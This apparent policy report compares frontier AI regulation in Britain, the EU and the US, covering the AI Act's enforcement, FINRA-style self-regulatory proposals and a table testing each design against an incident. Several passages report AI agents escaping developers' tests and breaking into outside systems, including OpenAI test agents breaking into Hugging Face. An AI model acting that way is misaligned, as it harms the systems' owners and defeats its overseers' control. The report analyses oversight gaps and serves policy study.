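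After Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, Narayan gave a third reason for having no bill. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, he told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

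John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. Developers risk a lawsuit from the owners if they train on unlicensed work, but with licences they may train any model they like. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad, which include nearly all the strongest ones. The picture agency Getty dropped its claim about training in a British case against Stability AI after accepting that it had no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

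A better argument for waiting was that a statute written too narrowly in 2024 might have missed the worst incidents of 2026, in which models escaped from developers' own tests. The law Kyle described in 2024 was mainly about testing models before release. But this risk is a reason to write broad powers, and it became a less persuasive reason for having none once the incidents had happened.

### Two committees ask for a regulator

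On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) describes existing law as unfit to prevent the harms the committee foresees. British law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, so responsibility falls on the user rather than the designer. The committee also found that regulators could not test a system before release or stop a release that posed unacceptable risks.

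Some regulators were less worried. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the privacy regulator told the committee that AI's challenges to data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". It already had a statute and enforcement powers for data protection, so its confidence there is weak evidence that existing law can handle frontier models.

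The Commons business committee concentrated on those models in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November. Developers had promised the committee that they would not release anything unsafe, but it found that each company set its own threshold and judged its own compliance. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee wanted a bill in the next session and a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training and block a release.

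The government had two months to answer the human rights committee (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). In a letter dated 23 September, Narayan had told the business committee's chair that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was at a tipping point. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute had warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

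Burnham still did not announce a frontier AI bill. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan for the G20, the group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. It puts duties on data centres and essential services such as water and energy, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan had said in October that ministers might strengthen the bill to deal with near misses and loss of control over AI. But the amendment announced on 30 November provided only for a review of whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

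Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He prefers an international agreement, which makes some sense because most leading developers are American or Chinese. But Britain can set conditions for selling a model in its own market without anyone else's agreement, as the EU has done. The next day, Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "Principles are not laws."

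### What the EU's AI Act lets the Commission do

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models separately from particular uses of AI. Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

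The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, and then require the developer to reduce a risk or restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Act is not a licensing system.

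The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only a year later. EU lawmakers started the chapter on general-purpose models early, left the chapter on enforcement at the Act's general start date, and specifically delayed the article on fines. The gap gave developers time to adapt to a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. The code was due in May 2025 and appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began, so some grace period was reasonable. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

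### What the Omnibus delayed

In 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review. It delayed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
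| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | AI Office |
| Enforcement powers over those models | August 2026 | Unchanged | AI Office |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 | Mainly national authorities |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | Mainly national authorities |
| Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | December 2026 | National authorities and the AI Office |

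The last row is a new ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes. It started to apply on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Suppose a Spanish firm builds a tool for screening job applicants on an American company's AI model. The AI Office supervises the American developer, while a Spanish authority will supervise the firm's tool. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply to the firm until December 2027, although data protection and discrimination law already do. If the American developer sells a chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office can supervise both the model and the chatbot. Dividing supervision this way leaves fewer gaps than dividing it only by sector, but it depends on the national authorities being ready, and many governments missed the August 2025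 deadline for choosing them.

The best argument for the delay was that technical standards were missing. The Act requires high-risk systems to have, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy, and the standards are supposed to turn such phrases into something a firm can test. European standards bodies were due to finish them by April 2025 but did not. Without them, a small firm would have had to guess what the law required or pay for legal advice that was itself uncertain.

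Companies also complained about costs and competition. In July 2025 a group of European firms including Airbus and ASML asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission at first refused any pause, then in November proposed delaying only the high-risk rules. It estimated that its whole package of digital reforms, which included much more than the delay, would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029.

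Opponents replied that people turned down by a faulty hiring or credit system would wait longer for protection, and that firms that had prepared on time would lose their advantage. The competitiveness argument is also weakened by the fact that American and Chinese companies have to follow the same rules when they sell in Europe, although small European firms have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of compliance. Frontier developers are mostly large and already had a code of practice, so neither the cost nor the missing standards affected them much, and it made sense to treat them differently.

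### The Commission's first test

The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins by their models. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that it received replies on 24 November.

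In early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies but might wait until January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" about the incidents. It had not announced any formal proceedings, restriction or fine against either company over them.

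The Act may not cover models that escape during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that arise from "development". The Commission could argue that a company already selling such models must control the risks of developing the next one. OpenAI could answer that the exemption applies because its agents ran on an unreleased model. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an accidental break-in does not easily fit that definition.

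### Fewer blockers did not mean faster law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and more than five years passed before it could enforce the rules on models. The original proposal was mainly about uses of AI, but it was still before the European Parliament when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so lawmakers could add general-purpose models to it. When the first prominent American proposals for licensing came in May 2023, there was no such bill to add them to.

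Opponents nearly stopped the European rules too. In the Council, where national governments vote, at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind systems like ChatGPT and preferred codes of conduct. The three have about 47% of the population, so they needed only one more country. In December they accepted a compromise that reserved the heaviest duties for models with systemic risk.

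The EU therefore has about as many bodies that can block a law as the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president must normally agree. But EU proposals do not automatically expire after an election, and no EU chamber has a rule like the Senate's 60-vote rule. The AI Act also applies directly in every member state, so lawmakers negotiating it also settled how far national governments could add their own rules. In Congress, the equivalent dispute over state laws has held up federal legislation since 2025.

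Britain had the fewest blockers but passed no AI law. Its ministers could have introduced a bill in any session but chose not to, much as the Federal Reserve's leaders had declined to use their power over mortgages. One reported reason, the fear of losing AI companies to other countries, resembles Alan Greenspan's worry in 1998 that swaps business would move to London.

Once a law has a start date, those who want to delay it have to pass another law. The Omnibus came into force six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun, so another week of negotiations would have let them take effect. In Britain and the United States, by contrast, companies could keep their existing freedom if legislators did nothing. The EU's rules on models are now harder to block by legislative delay, but the Commission can still hesitate to enforce them. A formal case against OpenAI and Anthropic could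 increase tensions with Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

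## Proposed designs for a frontier AI regulator, tested against these obstacles

By July 2026 Google, the US Treasury secretary and a recent Harvard law graduate had all proposed regulating frontier AI through a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that makes binding rules under government supervision. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC. Other writers proposed regulating companies instead of models, or preparing the government to act later. OpenAI wanted to build on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office.

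### How FINRA works

Brokerage firms must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so its more than 3,000 members can't escape a rule by leaving. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how the rest of the system works. Industry fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. Minor rule changes take effect on publication, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes first need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA can fine a firm or bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

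Thomas thinks AI developers need such a body because a company that tests a model for longer releases it later and may lose customers to its rivals. The companies could agree to test for equally long, but that agreement could break antitrust law. Congress can make it legal and compulsory. An SRO can also pay market salaries and revise its tests without waiting for new legislation.

FINRA is a less useful precedent for the testing itself. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* notes that FINRA generally does little to vet particular investments before firms sell them. The proposed AI versions would test each model before release, which is closer to approving a drug than to supervising a broker.

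### A similar body for AI

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed plan. Any developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the proposed body. The supervising agency would update that threshold, because members would be tempted to set it in their own favor. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

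Thomas's April proposal gave every member company a seat on the board. By July he wanted the members to elect the industry directors, so that no single company could easily push through rules that hurt its rivals. Independent directors would outnumber industry directors by two or three. A new director would need a majority of both groups, and the agency could veto the choice. Directors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

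The SRO's technical staff would draft rules, the board would approve them, and the agency would have the final say. The agency could set a deadline for the SRO to propose a rule on a subject it had ignored, and write its own rule if the response was inadequate. Thomas took this from two existing arrangements. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard, and the SEC can rewrite the rules of the SROs it supervises.

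Separate staff would audit how developers train, test and monitor their models. Even models used only internally would have to pass safety tests before use. Most disputes would end in a settlement. In the rest, a developer could appeal to the board, the agency and then a federal court. The SRO would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing. The agency would concentrate on suspensions and large fines, but could also act directly if the SRO did nothing.

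Thomas proposes paying for all this with a levy on companies that sell computing power, within limits set by statute. They would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten the budget. The levy would also avoid the annual appropriations that exposed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator to pressure from Congress.

His two articles leave unclear how quickly the SRO could change its tests. In April he said small changes could take effect at once, as they do at FINRA. In July he wrote that the Constitution forbids SRO rules from taking effect without government approval. If that applies to every change in a test, the SRO loses part of its main advantage over an ordinary agency.

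### How much power can a private body have?

American courts let private bodies help regulate only if public officials keep the final authority. According to a Cato Institute commentary, this limit tends to turn self-regulation into government regulation. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the stock exchanges to lead while government kept a "shotgun" behind the door. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change the exchanges' rules. More recently, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case.

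An AI body that could block a model's release would have similar power over a developer. It might be unconstitutional if it had little supervision, but enough supervision to satisfy a court might make it as slow as the agency it was meant to improve on.

The Cato Institute therefore prefers a network of small private bodies, each overseen by an agency that already has expertise in the risk it covers. A body for hacking might answer to CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, and a body for biological risks might answer to the health department. The private bodies would write standards and run tests, but only an agency could compel disclosure, impose sanctions or stop a release. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for testing.

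This is probably the design most likely to survive a court challenge, but it could recreate the jurisdictional gap. The commentary doesn't say which agency would deal with a model that escaped its developer's control. It also acknowledges that developers might seek out the most lenient agency, much as banks turned to their own regulators for exemptions from Georgia's lending law.

The SEC's history is also less discouraging than the commentary suggests. The drift towards government control took about forty years, and the Cato Institute accepts that some of it was justified. People who want a federal AI regulator might be happy with an SRO that slowly became one.

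### Google's version and the Bessent plan

Google published a plan for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, followed with an essay on 14 July. Under the proposal, as described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

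The second stage may never come, because a voluntary scheme can remove the urgency for Congress to act, as the GAO found with derivatives dealers in the 1990s.

On 17 July Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body that would report to the SEC. Their unnamed sources said the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street, which feared AI-driven hacking, and developers who disliked the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. Nobody had settled what the body would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

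The SEC knows how to supervise an SRO, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge tests of a model's hacking or biological weapons capabilities. It also has no evident statutory authority over AI models, since FINRA's power comes from securities law and a model is not a security. A president could ask developers to join such a body, but only Congress could require them to.

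In mid-August officials briefed Trump and several developers on the plan. Trump then called Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who objected to it. Mint, citing Politico, reports that Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop the idea but wanted any appointees to share Trump's preference for light regulation. That month Zuckerberg also wrote that delaying a model by even a month would endanger America's lead over China.

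Trump's adviser David Sacks also opposed the plan. According to *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, a report by 张 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Sacks compared a government regulator to a vehicle licensing office where models would queue for approval. He preferred voluntary ratings like the film industry's.

Constantin (2026) concluded in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that the White House was only debating how much self-regulation to have. That understates the difference between the two options. FINRA can expel a member and the SEC can overrule FINRA, but a voluntary ratings body has no such power over a company that ignores it.

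Officials circulated a draft executive order for an SRO, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September Trump and the companies signed the voluntary accord instead. The accord does not require companies to publish their audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Zuckerberg's call may have contributed to this outcome, but the plan was still under review in early September, and Sacks had been opposing it separately.

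### Would the industry run its own regulator?

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. Read strictly, their letter rules out an SRO. Bessent himself told a House committee that month that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. His worry, unlike theirs, was that large developers would use regulation to keep out competitors.

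The Council on Foreign Relations compares an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies, which banks paid to rate their own securities before 2008. The comparison is only partly fair, because developers could not switch to another self-regulatory organization (SRO) the way banks could switch agencies. An SRO could still be lenient with all its members.

Thomas replies that members would want the SRO to scrutinise their rivals, since every rule costs some companies more than others. That should help with rules that affect companies differently, but not where the members agree, for example if they all wanted to avoid limits on the models they use internally. His better safeguards are the independent majority and the agency's power to write a rule itself. He adds that companies already lobby in private, and an SRO would at least have to publish its proposals.

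He argues that the cost of following safety rules would keep out few competitors, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars to develop. This is true for now, but a dozen large companies might also write rules against cheaper ways of building models.

The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that industry pay for shared testing equipment, but that only money from outside the industry pay for deciding what counts as safe. This would remove a conflict of interest that Thomas's levy only reduces. But if the outside money came from Congress, the standard-setters would again depend on yearly appropriations.

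### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most of the bills before Congress cover models or developers based on the amount of computation used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this amount is becoming a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Models also do better on many tasks when given more computing time to answer, which a limit on training computation does not count. Training computation is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide, for instance, whether to include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or that used in a failed run that the developer had to restart.

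They suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research. Suppose Company X spends $1.5 billion and trains many small models that work together, each using no more than 10²⁵ operations in training. Company Y spends $300 million and trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The spending rule would cover only X, while a rule set at 10²⁶ operations per model would cover only Y.

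Their approach also covers dangers that don't come from any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. They compare developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it ships.

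The main weakness is that a company like Company Y could build a dangerous model while spending less than the threshold. If training becomes cheaper, dangerous models will come from such companies more often. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need adjusting less often than a technical one, but Congress would still have to adjust it or let an agency do so. They also leave open what duties a covered company would have. Because their proposal only sets out which companies to regulate, it could be combined with many of the other designs.

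Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan is a much stricter form of company-based regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), charter fees would pay for a new authority, and executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their company complied. The plan doesn't define "AI company". The largest developers would also depend on Congress for their right to operate, so a delayed vote could close a business that had done nothing wrong.

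### Preparing before acting

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* starts from the same problem as Collingridge. Rules written early may be wrong, but governments need years to hire experts and build institutions, so they cannot wait for certainty. The paper proposes that governments build the ability to regulate now and decide later how to use it. Governments would collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, share information with allies and learn to test models. Legislators would let officials update legal definitions without a new statute.

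In 1998, the CFTC's opponents treated its questions as a threat. A standing duty to report would make that kind of question routine. The authors say the burden on companies would be negligible, which seems right for whistleblower protection but less so for the compulsory testing on their list.

A government can also lose regulatory capacity before using it. A statute would protect reporting requirements better than Biden's executive order did, but officials can still decline to use their powers, as the Federal Reserve did with mortgage lending.

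### Building on CAISI

OpenAI's June 2026 policy paper, as Thomas summarises it, treats CAISI as the core of expertise to build around. This is attractive because CAISI already has testers and agreements with developers, so Congress would not have to start from nothing.

Thomas agrees about the expertise but would split CAISI. Its model testers would leave NIST, the measurement agency, and become the SRO's supervisor elsewhere in the Commerce Department. NIST would keep the work on technical standards and foreign models, since companies cooperate with it partly because it is not a regulator. In April he had wanted an entirely new agency, to avoid disrupting CAISI's existing work.

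He also concedes that Commerce tends to favour industry. A larger problem is that writing CAISI into law would not give it the power to see models or stop them unless Congress granted those powers too.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 a large number of AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally, using an unreleased model, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's August report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

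So for a week after the attack, even OpenAI did not know what had happened. Victims cannot be relied on to give warning either, since PYMNTS reports that some organisations never noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into their systems. The table shows what each proposal could have done if it had been in force.

| Proposal | Who could have acted | When, and on what information | With whose consent |
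| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thomas's SRO | Its auditors; the agency, for a suspension | Before the test, from an audit; after 20 July, from OpenAI | The agency's, for the rule they were enforcing |
| Google's version | Nobody | It reviews models only shortly before release | OpenAI's, in the voluntary stage |
| Bessent plan | Probably nobody | It too seems to concern release | Not settled |
| Cato Institute's network | A private cybersecurity body; CISA, for a suspension | Before the test, from an audit; after 20 July, from OpenAI | CISA's, for anything compulsory |
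| Company-based regulation | Whichever agency Congress chose | At any time, because OpenAI itself is covered | Depends on the duties Congress wrote |
| Radical Optionality | An agency with trained staff | From routine reports or a whistleblower | Depends on its powers |
| CAISI, without new powers | CAISI's testers | Before the test, if OpenAI had shared the model | OpenAI's |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | When OpenAI wanted to release the model | None |
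| Great American AI Act draft | Auditors; Commerce, through the courts | Before the test, from an audit; afterwards, from an incident report | A court's, to compel OpenAI |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | After 20 July, if he found an imminent catastrophic risk | None outside Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably nobody | It leaves out internal tests | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce | After a report, if the risk was catastrophic | A federal judge's |

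Four of the proposals would probably not have covered the test because they focus on models that a company releases or offers to others. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would at least have given the Energy Department a say before OpenAI sold this model. ARI complained about the same gap in its letter. The revised FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Much of that work also happens before release.

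The emergency powers would have come too late to help Hugging Face. Under Anthropic's draft, an outside evaluator must report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. An evaluator who learned of the break-in on 20 July could have waited until 23 July to report it, ten days after the attack ended. The Commerce Department would then have had to persuade a judge that the model might soon do catastrophic harm, which the draft defines much as the FRONTIER Act does. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has done harm on that scale. The FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary act without a judge. Either power would have mattered more if OpenAI had refused to stop the agents itself.

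A rule on how to contain dangerous tests would have had the best chance of preventing the attack, because it would have applied before 11 July. Ordinary safety testing might not have helped, since the agents escaped during a test. A regulator that only required more tests of hacking ability could make such accidents more common. Thomas's auditors could have checked the containment, but only if the SRO had already written a rule about it.

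### Jurisdiction, vetoes, timing and independence

| Design | Jurisdiction | Inter-agency veto | Legislative timing | Political independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thomas's SRO | Clear, including internal use | One supervisor, but others control secret information | Slow; needs a long statute | Fairly strong, if courts accept the board |
| Google's version | Clear only for models near release | Unclear; no supervisor chosen | Quick to start, slow to become binding | Depends on who appoints the experts |
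| Bessent plan | Doubtful without a new statute | High; SEC, Treasury and Commerce all have a stake | Quick by executive order, but only if voluntary | Weak; the next president could cancel it |
| Cato Institute's network | Divided, with a possible gap for loss of control | High; several agencies must agree | Slow; Congress must define each body's role | Mixed; the agencies answer to the president |
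| Company-based regulation | Clear for big spenders | Depends on the agency | Needs a statute, but fewer later amendments | Not addressed |
| Radical Optionality | Clear for information, weaker for action | Low for reports, higher for tests | Easier to pass in parts | Weak; staff and budgets can go |
| CAISI in statute | Clear for testing only | High; the NSA does similar work | Nearest; a House committee approved a bill in June | Weak; it sits inside a department |

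Thomas's SRO does best on independence, because the president can now dismiss the heads of most agencies but could not dismiss the SRO's directors. A president could still order the supervising agency to reject the board's rules or veto its new directors. The Cato Institute also argues that the more a body can coerce companies, the more its leaders need to answer to elected officials, so a court might object to the directors' protection from dismissal, which is the feature Thomas values most.

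Intelligence agencies could gain a veto over any design that involves testing models, because the testing would involve secret information. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that FINRA has never produced a finding that was itself a national security asset, while an AI tester soon would. The tester's staff would need security clearances, and the government could deny the clearances or classify the findings. None of the proposals explains what would happen if the tester wanted to publish a flaw and the NSA wanted to keep it secret.

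Thomas argued in April that a bill creating a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could pass because industry wanted federal law to override state laws, safety advocates wanted binding rules, and each needed the other's support. The November election weakened that bargain, because House Democrats will no longer need to offer industry the override. An SRO might get around the White House's objection to a new federal rulemaking body because it would be private, but a government agency would still have to approve its rules.

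Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to sponsor a voluntary body, protect its members from antitrust suits and buy AI only from companies that follow its standards. Developers that sell to the government would have a reason to join. But the reporting duty that Biden imposed under the same Act lasted less than fifteen months.
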